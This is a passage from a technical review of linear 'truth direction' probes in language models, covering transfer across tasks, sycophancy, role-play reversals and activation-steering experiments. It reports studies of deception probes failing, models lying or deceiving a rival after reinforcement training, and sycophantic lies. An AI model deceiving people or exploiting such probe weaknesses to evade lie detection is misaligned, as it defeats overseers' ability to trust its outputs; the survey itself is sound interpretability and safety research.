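Another problem with the PopQA results is that the automatic marking counted requests for clarification as wrong answers. These requests made up 22% of Llama-3.2-3b's responses and 16% of Qwen-2.5-3b's. They were rare in the training data, so even a probe that recognized factual errors perfectly might have misjudged them.

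Bhandari and colleagues also restricted the activations of Gemma-2-2b-it to the directions in which they were largest overall. With 16 directions, a retrained non-linear probe kept 72% of its advantage over chance on TriviaQA, but its transfer to PopQA was no longer significant. Keeping the full transfer took about 256 directions. The researchers ranked directions by size, not by their relation to correctness, so correctness may need fewer dimensions than that. The result still shows that a few directions can hold most of the signal on the training dataset but miss the part that transfers.

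### From simple statements to deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on simple statements could detect strategic deception, in which a model writes its own text, often at length, and has a reason to mislead. According to von Klinski and colleagues, the model produces the same factual sentence under instructions to be honest and under instructions to be dishonest, and a logistic regression probe learns to distinguish the two cases from the activation at each token. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that such probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception that was not in their training data.

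This transfer is impressive but not direct evidence for a truth direction. The sentences are the same under both instructions, so the probe learns to distinguish the instructions rather than true and false content. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains similar probes, tests them on ten deception datasets, and concludes that they detect intent.

Later tests were less favourable. Von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt the probe for Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on characters with false beliefs. Its AUROC was 0.862 when the true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones followed a character prompt, but 0.438 when both followed the same character prompt. Much of the first score therefore probably came from the difference between the prompts. Al Zami and colleagues report another failure on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by four models. In one of its datasets,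 models falsely deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. A probe trained on similar instruction pairs had an AUROC of 0.12 there, so it usually rated the honest responses as more deceptive than the lies.

Probes trained on the truth of statements can also transfer to role-play if the format is similar. Von Klinski and colleagues compared three sets of training data. The first contained plain and negated statements about cities and translations. The second presented the same statements as a chat assistant's replies. The third added statements about chemical elements and questions that the system prompt told the model to answer incorrectly. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

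| Training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Chat format plus instructed errors | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the last test, the correct answer breaks an instruction. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe scores "(13)" and "[11]". The first two probes almost always gave a higher score to the wrong answer that followed the instruction. In their training data, true statements never conflicted with instructions. The perfect score in the last row is unsurprising because the added questions included such conflicts. The score of 0.976 on role-play is more informative because the training data contained no such characters.

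Jayabahu isolated the same problem in a game. The model receives a secret bit (0 or 1) and should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite value. With an ally, the true value and the required answer always match, so a probe trained only on ally cases could be detecting either one. Jayabahu trained a Gemma-2-9B model by reinforcement learning until it deceived the rival every time. At the last layer, the probe trained only on ally cases had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival cases, while one trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000.

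A near-zero score for a truth probe therefore doesn't show that a deceptive model no longer represents the truth. But the game is limited evidence for a general truth direction, because the prompt states the bit and the second probe may have just detected a copy of it.

### Falsehoods earlier in a conversation

The position of a falsehood also affects transfer. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) turned 5,202 true and false statements into short conversations in three formats, each ending with the assistant's true or false claim. They made longer versions by adding unrelated small talk after the claim. They tested Llama-3-8b-Instruct and Ministral-8b-Instruct, always reading the activation of the final token and leaving the test topic out of the training data.

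Logistic regression probes trained on single statements worked well on the short conversations but poorly on the long ones. Training the probes on a short conversation format instead didn't help, and the TTPD classifier from *Truth is Universal* failed in a similar way. The researchers suspected that after the small talk, the final token's activation contained less information about the earlier claim.

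To test this, the researchers ended every conversation with a fixed phrase asking the model to consider whether the conversation contained truths or lies. Transfer from short to long conversations improved greatly in all three formats, though accuracy fell slightly between some short formats. A control phrase about counting letters also helped, but less. So some of the benefit came from giving every conversation the same ending, and the rest from directing the model back to the question of truth. A probe can evidently fail because it reads the wrong token, even when the model can still recover the information.

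The conversations were prewritten, so the models had not chosen to lie. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens also centred the activations separately for each format and topic, so their results, like Marks and Tegmark's, show how well the direction generalizes but not how well the cut-off does.

Probes can also fail for reasons other than token position. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B's activations at the "Yes" or "No" answers to general questions, with no preceding conversation. After a user declared it "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, the probe began to score false answers higher than true ones.

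Adding opposite-day examples to the training data gave a direction that worked in opposite-day conversations but still reversed in others. After a dialogue in which the model made unusual claims about chakras, the probe scored false answers above true ones on questions about chakras, though it still separated true from false answers to general science questions. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions also fell, from 78% to 0%.

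Lampinen and colleagues attribute the reversals to role-play. When a script had two copies of a model argue over whether they were conscious, the probe's scores switched back and forth depending on which side was being argued. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even when their content was just as counterfactual.

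## Whether there is one general truth direction or several

A probe trained on many tasks transfers further than a probe trained on one. This could be because the language model has one general truth direction that training on narrow data fails to isolate, or because it has a separate direction for each kind of task and training on varied data combines them into one probe.

### Error detectors that fail on other tasks

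The case for several directions rests mainly on probes that predict whether a model's own answer is correct. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters write free-text answers to questions from ten datasets. The tasks included quiz questions, mathematics, judging the sentiment of film reviews and identifying what pronouns refer to. The researchers labelled each answer right or wrong and trained linear probes to predict the label.

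Probe performance depended heavily on which token was probed. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the answer's correctness depends only on "Hartford", and probes worked best on such tokens. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7b-instruct on three datasets. Winobias tests whether models interpret pronouns correctly in sentences where gender stereotypes can mislead them. The last row uses the model's output score for the least likely token of the answer instead of a probe.

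| Detector | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe, end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Output score of the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other nine datasets, using the token and layer that suited the test dataset best. They reported the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so a reversed ranking counted as a success. Most scores were above 0.5, but this measure cannot fall below 0.5. The scores were also little higher than the AUROC of the output score. The probes did transfer between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and film roles) or common-sense reasoning. The researchers conclude that models have many "skill-specific" truthfulness mechanisms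 and no universal one.

Subtracting the output score from a probe's score is a fair test of whether the probe is useful, but a model may represent truth even if the probe does only slightly better than the model's outputs.

These probes may also have learned something other than truth. A probe at the end of the question, before the model had written an answer, still had an AUROC of 0.76 on TriviaQA. It was probably measuring whether the model could answer the question. Arithmetic and film trivia questions are hard for different reasons, so a probe for difficulty would transfer badly between them even if the model had a single direction for the truth of statements.

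### Nearly perpendicular probes

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, looked for a geometric explanation of such failures. They used seven datasets: three of general factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), one of reading comprehension, one of biology and two of arithmetic problems. Another language model graded the answers. In the main experiment, they trained logistic regression probes on the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct at the token that ends the answer. The probes transferred among the three sets of factual questions, but not between factual questions, biology and arithmetic.

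Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 and transferred well. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59. The researchers also trained probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, so that each probe used only some of the 3,584 dimensions. Most pairs shared less than 15% of these dimensions, while TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared over 30%.

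Armstrong and colleagues found smaller cosine similarities between their truth directions for school science questions, biology exam questions and TruthfulQA. The similarities were all below 0.15 in absolute value in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, but the directions partly aligned in Gemma-2-2B.

"Orthogonal" is too strong for some of the results from Azizian and colleagues. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, and two random directions in 3,584 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero. Probes with a cosine of 0.3 would therefore be far more similar than expected by chance.

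More varied training data did not solve the problem. A probe trained on six of the datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. Azizian and colleagues also used the seventh dataset's labels to find the best weighted sum of six probes, each trained on one of the other datasets. This sum also did worse than the seventh dataset's own probe, so the best direction for the seventh task contains something that the other six lack. A non-linear system of 16 small networks, with another component that chose among them for each input, did no better than a single linear probe trained on the same six datasets.

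All these comparisons measure probes against one trained on the target task. A probe can fall short of that standard even if the tasks share a substantial part of their truth directions. Still, the practical loss was large. The researchers wanted to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. Ordinary probes accepted, on average, 34% of wrong answers and 52% of correct ones. The most cautious way of setting the cut-off reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to 9%, but also reduced the share of correct answers accepted to 24%.

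### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues propose that truth directions of every degree of generality coexist in a model. They argue that poor transfer does not rule out a general direction, because the training data may have failed to single it out, and that good transfer does not rule out narrow ones. They tested the proposal by comparing five kinds of truth.

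| Kind of truth | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | 99 < 100. | 99 < 90. |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Ethical | Calling a wrong action wrong | Calling a wrong action "not wrong" |

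Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four kinds, and the researchers removed poor ones by hand. The ethical examples came from an existing dataset. Some false statements contain "not" and others have a wrong number or detail, so a probe could not rely on affirmative wording alone. The researchers gave each statement to Llama 3.3 70B as the model's own reply to a request for a fact. The logistic regression probes used layer 33 activations averaged over the reply.

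Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of truth, and all five transferred well to the other kinds. The AUROC for transfer from definitional to empirical truth was 0.99. "Peter Pan can fly" is true only within a story, so a direction that works for both fiction and facts about chromosomes seems to track agreement with the accepted account of a subject, which is broader than truth about the world.

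Two other datasets contained lies. To collect sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues first asked the model multiple-choice science questions and recorded its answers. They then repeated each question after a short biography in which the user claimed expertise and named an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. They paired each lie with a case in which the same user named the model's original answer and the model kept it. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone cannot distinguish them.

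In the other dataset, a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements. True and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell followed the prompt, and the true ones counted as lies because they broke the instruction.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on both kinds of lie. On the reversed dataset, that result fits neither a probe that followed literal truth regardless of the prompt, which should have scored near 0, nor one that followed the instruction, which should have scored near 1. A probe trained on the reversed dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, as one would expect if it had partly learned to score false statements higher.

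Persuasion might also explain the failure on sycophancy. The model switched answers in 8.5% of cases, more often when it had been unsure. It may sometimes have accepted the apparent expert's answer, in which case it was not asserting something it represented as false. The researchers kept only questions on which the model had originally been fairly confident, and they got similar results when they kept only those it had originally answered correctly. This makes persuasion a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

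Separate probes did not transfer between some pairs of datasets, but a probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on every one. Some directions therefore work even across those pairs.

### Why perpendicular probes can agree

Ying and colleagues also found ordinary cosines near zero between many of their probes, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. They attribute the low cosines to directions in which the activations vary little. Llama 3.3 70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions but varied substantially along fewer than 200 directions. A probe's weights in the remaining directions hardly affect its scores but count fully toward the ordinary cosine.

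They therefore weight the cosine by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations. For probes w_A and w_B, the result is

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

The Σ here covers true and false statements together, unlike the Σ used to correct a mass-mean probe. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test statements, because its numerator is the covariance of those scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations.

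A two-dimensional example shows how far the measures can differ. Suppose the activations have variance 4 along the first coordinate, which encodes whether a statement is true, and variance 0.01 along the second, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. One probe is (1, 3) and the other is (1, −3).

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine | (1 − 9) / 10 | −0.80 |
| Weighted cosine | (4 − 0.09) / (4 + 0.09) | 0.96 |

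The ordinary cosine suggests that the probes are nearly opposed, but they rank the statements almost identically.

On the real data, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In five simulations with different distributions of activations, the weighted cosine accounted for at least 95% and the ordinary cosine for 1% to 55%.

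The weighted cosine's close fit with transfer follows largely from how it is defined. A probe trained on the test domain separates true from false almost perfectly there, so any other probe whose scores correlate strongly with that probe's scores must also separate them. Calculating the weighted cosine requires labelled data from the new domain to train the test-domain probe, and anyone with those labels could test transfer directly. The weighted cosine therefore helps explain transfer, but it can't be used to predict transfer to a domain without labels.

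It does weaken one argument for several directions. Two probes can detect the same thing even when the ordinary cosine between them is small, so the small cosines that Azizian and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues report don't by themselves show that the probes detect different things. It doesn't affect the evidence from transfer failures, which the researchers measured without the cosine.

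### Removing directions one at a time

Training on everything finds general directions, but finding a direction that works in only one domain takes more effort. Ying and colleagues did this by repeatedly deleting directions from the activations. If v is a direction of length 1, the activation without it is

x′ = x − (v·x)v

All the new activations score zero along v, so a probe trained on them has to find another direction. The procedure has four steps:

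1. Train a probe on all domains together and record its direction.
2. Delete that direction from every activation, train again and repeat. This gave five general directions, all perpendicular to one another.
3. Do the same for groups of domains that still have a signal in common, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth.
4. Train a separate probe on each domain, using only what remains.

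The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical truth to 100% on a test in which a model lies about insider trading. The other four also worked across domains. The directions from the last step were accurate on their own domain but mostly close to chance elsewhere.

A second experiment looked for directions between these extremes. The researchers used LEACE, an erasure method, to remove everything a linear probe could use to detect one kind of truth, then trained new probes on all the kinds. The new probes performed at chance on the erased kind. Those trained on the other kinds were still perfect on their own data, which could not happen if every kind of truth depended on the same direction. But these probes now transferred to some kinds and failed on others. Erasing one kind had evidently removed directions that some of the remaining kinds shared.

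Ying and colleagues then fitted a simple model to all the transfer and erasure results. It attributed most of the signal to directions shared by three to six domains, and little to directions shared by all domains or specific to one. The model assumes that AUROC above chance is a sum of contributions from separate groups of directions, so the exact allocation is less reliable than the erasure results.

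The evidence for narrow directions also has a weakness, because a direction that works on only one dataset could reflect a shortcut, such as a pattern in how Gemini words false statements about fiction. The researchers acknowledge that their generated statements may contain such patterns.

### Sycophancy before and after chat training

Ying and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with chat versions trained further to act as assistants. They trained probes on four of the five kinds of truth and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively for the chat versions. The chat version of the smallest of the three Llama models also had a lower AUROC than its base version. Two Qwen models showed the same drop only when the probes had a much stronger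 penalty on large weights.

The researchers suggest that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but the comparison shows only that chat training changes both. Even in the base models, 0.74 is too low for reliable detection.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports better transfer from a different set-up. Its direction is the average difference in end-of-prompt activations between prompts where a user gives a wrong answer to a quiz question and prompts where the user gives a right one. On a separate set of true and false statements, this direction had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

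The two results are compatible. Pandey's direction separates true from false claims by the user before the model has replied, so it tracks something close to the ordinary truth of statements. Ying and colleagues take their measurements from the model's reply. A model could represent the user's claim as false and then agree with it in a reply that does not register as false along the same direction.

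Pandey also tested whether the direction might simply represent agreement. On contested opinions, where no answer is factually right, the direction separating agreement from disagreement had an absolute cosine below 0.14 with the factual direction, compared with cosines of 0.43 to 0.81 between the sycophancy and factual directions. These are ordinary cosines, so the low value is weaker evidence than the successful transfer.

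### What a joint probe can be made of

One probe can work on every dataset even if the model doesn't have a single concept of truth. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is positive for true factual statements, negative for false ones, and zero in conversations that test for sycophancy. The second coordinate is positive for honest answers in those conversations, negative for sycophantic ones, and zero for factual statements. A probe that adds the two coordinates would work on both datasets.

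| Example | Activation | Factual probe (1, 0) | Sycophancy probe (0, 1) | Joint probe (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statement | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| False statement | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Honest answer | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sycophantic answer | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Each narrow probe performs at chance on the other domain, but their sum classifies both perfectly, even though the model in this example has nothing that represents truth in general. Finding several perpendicular joint directions would not show that it does. If each domain had its signal on five coordinates of its own, adding each coordinate from one domain to a different one from the other would give five perpendicular joint directions.

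Azizian and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of their seven datasets and found that, on real activations, the sum of these probes did about as well as a single probe trained on all seven. They take this as confirmation that the directions are orthogonal, arguing that overlapping probes would interfere when added. But probes that point partly the same way would reinforce each other, so the sum could match the joint probe even if the directions overlap.

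Testing a probe on a domain absent from its training data can distinguish a general direction from a combination of domain-specific ones. In the example, the joint probe would give a score of zero to a third domain with its own coordinate, whereas a general direction should still work. The transfer among the five kinds of truth is therefore better evidence for a general direction than the joint probe is. A probe trained on definitions worked on statements about chromosomes and Peter Pan, even though its training data contained no such statements.

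Two earlier results support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues' probe worked on kinds of task it had not been trained on, and Cho and colleagues' joint probes had an average AUROC between 0.73 and 0.91 on held-out datasets in each of the five instruction-trained models. These studies mostly used answers written by people or other models, while Azizian and colleagues used the model's own answers. This may explain some of the disagreement, because the errors in a model's own answers depend on which questions are difficult for it.

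For sycophantic lies, the joint probe could well be a sum of separate directions, since separate probes barely transferred either way. The reversed dataset makes this more likely. To succeed on it, the joint probe must score true statements above false ones in ordinary conversations and below them when the model is prompted to be dishonest, so it cannot be measuring factual truth alone. It might track whether a reply suits the conversation, or it might combine a truth direction with a second component that outweighs it when the model is prompted to be dishonest.

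Ying and colleagues consider that the general directions may be combinations of narrow ones. One reason is that steering along the general direction slightly worsened the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along most of the narrow ones improved it.

### Counting, arithmetic and the wording of the prompt

Both the kind of truth and the difficulty of checking a statement can limit how well probes transfer. Poulis and colleagues kept the subject the same and made the statements harder to check. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on simple statements about cities still worked on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a country, but their performance fell close to chance on longer lists.

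Probes trained and tested on two-city lists had an AUROC of about 1, while those for lists of three to five cities had about 0.8. Going from three cities to four or five lowered the score very little. If statement length were the main cause, the score should have kept falling, so the need to count is the more likely explanation.

Arithmetic shows a similar decline. Probes trained on sums with one operation did worse on two and even worse on three. Training on two operations did not help much, and the AUROC on three was still below 0.65.

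Truth also became readable in later layers for longer lists and arithmetic than for simple statements about cities, which is consistent with the model having to compute an intermediate result first. A layer that works for one task may therefore be too early for another.

These failures could occur even if the model has only one concept of truth. The model may not have finished counting when it reaches the final full stop, in which case no probe could read the correct label there. Poulis and colleagues did not measure how well the models themselves answered. But unfinished counting can't explain the whole failure, because the truth of five-city statements was partly readable along a different direction.

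Asking the model to judge a statement also changed the direction. The researchers compared plain statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple city facts, the directions from the two formats were almost perpendicular, and probes trained on plain statements did much worse on the question format at certain layers. Differently worded questions gave closely aligned directions.

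The questions improved transfer in some cases. The average AUROC for transfer from one-operation sums to simple city statements rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and for the previously weak transfer from two-operation sums it rose to 0.96. Transfer to longer lists stayed poor.

Adding any extra text could have had this effect, so Poulis and colleagues also tried a meaningless sentence ("Green table running bright.") and an instruction to read the statement. Both changed the directions somewhat, but neither improved transfer as the question and cue did. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made almost no difference. Without "Answer", the directions stayed close to those for plain statements, so the effect apparently depends on both the question and the cue to answer it. A plausible explanation is that a model prepares a true/false judgment when it is about to give one, and that this judgment has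 a more uniform form across tasks than what the model computes while only reading.

The benefit varied by model. In the Gemma models, asking for a judgment mainly improved transfer from the counting statements to the simple ones. The experiments covered only four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models might have less trouble with counting.

### Sentences about the probe itself

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that no probe can match truth for every sentence. The argument adapts a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, which states that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for all its own sentences. English can describe a truth probe, so it can also express this sentence:

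"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

The sentence says that the probe labels it false, so it is false if the probe labels it true and true if the probe labels it false. Jansma calls this a paradox, but when an actual probe produces a definite label, the sentence has a clear truth value and the probe always gets it wrong.

Allowing scores between 0 and 1 helps only with some sentences. If "This sentence is not true" has the score x, it should also have the score 1 − x, so x must be 0.5. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent score, because any score below 0.5 would make it true and any other score would make it false.

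Jansma tested self-defeating sentences on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B. The probe had been trained on 120 labelled sentences and was 94% accurate on 36 others. Its scores for the self-defeating sentences showed no clear pattern. It did correctly label "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone was not the problem. Jansma presents this as a toy example, and the argument does not depend on it.

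The argument applies equally to a non-linear classifier or a collection of narrow probes, so it gives no reason to prefer several truth directions to one. It rules out a perfect detector for all of English, whereas the experiments on truth directions use simple factual statements, none of which mention the probe. Jansma accepts that probes along a single direction "work surprisingly well in simple cases". The counting results are a more serious limit in practice, because a statement about how many of five cities are in Germany is an ordinary factual claim.

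## Shifting activations to flip a model's truth judgments

A probe can detect whether a statement is true from a part of the activation that has no effect on what the model writes. Suppose that true statements have the activation (1, 1) and false ones (−1, −1), and that the layers that produce the answer use only the first coordinate. A probe that reads only the second coordinate is always right, but changing that coordinate doesn't change the answer. To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to shift activations along it and see whether the output changes.

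Researchers can add to the activation along a direction, which tests whether later layers respond to it, or remove the direction, which tests whether the model can do without it. The two tests can disagree. Suppose a model answers "true" when the sum of two activation coordinates is positive, and a false statement has both coordinates at −1, for a sum of −2. Adding 4 to the second coordinate raises the sum to 2 and flips the answer. Setting the second coordinate to zero raises the sum only to −1, so the answer stays "false".

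### Swapping Chicago for Toronto

Marks and Tegmark first had to find which activations to change. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with one true statement labelled TRUE (Tokyo is in Japan) and one false statement labelled FALSE (Hanoi is in Poland). The prompt then continued "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", so the right answer was FALSE. A second prompt was identical except that Toronto replaced Chicago, which made the right answer TRUE.

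They compared the two prompts by activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another:

1. Run the model on the Toronto prompt and store the residual stream activation of every token at every layer.
2. Run the model on the Chicago prompt, but replace one activation with the stored one for the same token and layer. The later layers compute from the replacement as usual.
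3. Record the log probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE as the next token.
4. Repeat for every token and layer.

A large rise towards TRUE means that the replaced activation carries information the answer depends on. Three groups of activations had this effect.

| Position of the activations | What they probably hold |
|---|---|
| The city's name | Which city the statement is about |
| The statement's last word and full stop | Whether the statement is true |
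| The end of the prompt | The answer the model is about to give |

Marks and Tegmark found direct evidence for the last row. When they applied the model's final output step to these activations, the top tokens were words such as "true" and "TRUE".

The middle row's interpretation is a hypothesis based on token position. "Canada" and the full stop are the same in both prompts, so their activations can differ only because attention heads have copied information from the city's name. "Canada" is the first token where the model has access to both the city and the country. The full stop has little meaning of its own, so the model could plausibly store a summary of the sentence there.

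However, besides changing the statement's truth, replacing Chicago with Toronto changes the city and creates a close association between city and country. The activation at the full stop could encode either of these instead of the statement's truth, and later layers could work out the answer from it. Patching replaces the whole activation, so it can show where the relevant information is, but not what it is. Shifting the activation along a single direction is a narrower test.

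The location also depends on the model. LLaMA-2-7B and 13B generally stored this information over the full stop, while the 70B model did so for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations.

### Adding and subtracting the direction

For the steering experiment, Marks and Tegmark took directions from probes trained on cities and number comparisons and applied them to statements about Spanish words. The prompt again contained two labelled examples, an incorrect translation of "fruta" and a correct one of "carne", followed by a new translation for the model to label. The probes' training data had included neither Spanish translation nor the labelling task.

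A probe fixes a direction but not how far to move along it. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that the shift gives the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one. For a probe with weights w, the scaled vector is

θ = w × [w·(μ⁺ − μ⁻)] / (w·w)

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of true and false statements. For a mass-mean probe, which uses the difference between the averages as its weights, θ is simply μ⁺ − μ⁻.

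The experiment added θ to the activations at the end of each false statement and subtracted it at the end of each true one. It shifted every activation in the middle group, which spans several layers. Because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, a shift at one layer is still present at the next. The total shift can therefore grow to several times θ, so the results don't show that a single step from "false" to "true" is enough.

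The result is a normalized indirect effect (NIE), the share of the model's normal true/false gap that the shift reproduces. The gap is the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over statements. For false statements,

NIE = (gap after the shift − normal gap for false statements) / (normal gap for true statements − normal gap for false statements)

Suppose the gap is normally −0.6 for false statements and +0.6 for true ones, and that adding θ raises the gap for false statements to +0.42. The NIE is then (0.42 + 0.6)/(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.85. For true statements, "true" and "false" are swapped in the formula.

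An NIE of 0 means the shift had no effect, and an NIE of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones. A value above 1 means the shift overshot. With the invented gaps, the model favors neither label on average at an NIE of 0.5, and it still favors the original label at lower values.

The NIE is convincing only if it is high in both directions. If the shift just garbled the activations and the model then labelled every statement FALSE, the NIE would be near 1 for true statements but near 0 for false ones.

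### The effect on Spanish translations

The table gives two NIEs for each direction, the first for getting the model to judge false statements as true and the second for the reverse.

| Direction trained on | Logistic regression, 13B | Mass-mean, 13B | Logistic regression, 70B | Mass-mean, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities + negated cities | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
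| Larger than | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| Larger than + smaller than | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| Likely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

In the main result, a direction learned from plain and negated statements about cities made the 13B model label wrong translations TRUE almost as confidently as right ones (0.85), and right translations FALSE almost as confidently as wrong ones (0.97). Later layers clearly respond to this direction, even on a topic absent from the probe's training data. The training statements had no TRUE or FALSE labels in their text, so the direction can't simply be a copy of those words in the prompt.

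The 70B model's scores are less balanced. With every truth direction, the NIE was at least 0.89 for making the model treat true statements as false, but between 0.54 and 0.81 for the reverse. Part of the first effect could be a general push towards FALSE. In the patching experiment, this model did not store information about translations over the full stop. The steering results therefore show that its later layers respond to a truth signal placed over the full stop, but the model may normally get the truth of a translation from somewhere else.

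### Why equally accurate probes steer differently

Logistic regression and mass-mean probes were about equally accurate on the translations, but their effects in the 13B model were very different. When the two scores in each cell are averaged, mass-mean directions outperform the alternatives in seven of the eight combinations of model and truth training data. The exception is plain cities in the 70B model.

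The earlier two-dimensional example, in which the first coordinate carries truth and the second carries formality, shows how this can happen. True statements average (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), so the mass-mean shift is (2, 0), which moves the average false statement onto the average true one. The more accurate probe points along (4, −3), the direction that logistic regression would find with unlimited data. The scaling rule gives a shift of (1.28, −0.96) along that direction. This is enough for the probe to classify the average false statement as true, but it covers only 64% of the distance along the truth coordinate and also changes the formality coordinate.

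The logistic regression shift is also shorter, at 1.6 compared with 2. In general, the scaling rule makes a shift shorter the more its direction differs from μ⁺ − μ⁻. Some of the advantage of mass-mean directions in Marks and Tegmark's table may therefore come from their longer shifts.

Adding "smaller than" comparisons to the training data made the 13B probe more accurate on translations but weakened steering. The mass-mean NIEs fell from 0.71 to 0.26 and from 0.79 to 0.53. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising but do not explain it.

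Their account of a second feature offers a partial explanation. In the 13B model, combining "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons should cancel that feature and leave the truth component intact. The NIE would have stayed the same if only the truth component affected the answers, so much of the original effect probably came from the second feature, though it isn't clear why that feature would matter for Spanish words. In the 70B model, where both kinds of comparison separate along a common direction, adding "smaller than" hardly changed the scores.

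### The direction from merely likely text

The last row of the table complicates the claim that the model uses a truth direction. The "likely" dataset consists of passages that end in an expected or an unexpected token, not factual statements to judge. Yet its mass-mean direction had an NIE of 0.70 for making the 13B model judge false translations as true, close to the 0.77 from the cities dataset alone and far above the 0.26 from the combined number comparisons.

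This makes 0.70 a more suitable baseline than zero. The direction from plain and negated statements about cities exceeds that baseline by only 0.15 when it is used to make false statements look true. When it is used to make true statements look false, it exceeds the corresponding baseline by 0.43 (0.97 against 0.54), and by 0.68 in the 70B model. Making true statements look false is therefore the stronger evidence that the truth direction contributes something beyond expectedness.

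Marks and Tegmark suggest that the "likely" direction works because truth and text probability correlate at 0.95 among the translations. But this correlation doesn't by itself explain why adding the vector changes the model's judgments. Either the later layers use text probability as a sign of truth when they label a statement, or the mass-mean directions for "likely" and truth overlap. They leave open why the "likely" direction steers so well when its probe is poor at classifying truth overall.

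We can't tell from the existing scores whether truth or expectedness explains the steering effect. One test would be to subtract from the truth direction its component along the "likely" direction and steer with the remainder. If the labels still flipped, expectedness could not account for the effect. The scores do show that a large steering effect doesn't guarantee that a direction tracks truth. The combined number comparisons gave a much better truth probe than "likely" did, but a smaller steering effect in the 13B model.

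### From a premise to its conclusion

A model might use a truth direction only when it outputs a truth label. It would be making stronger use of the direction if the truth of one statement affected how it represented another. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this with school science questions.

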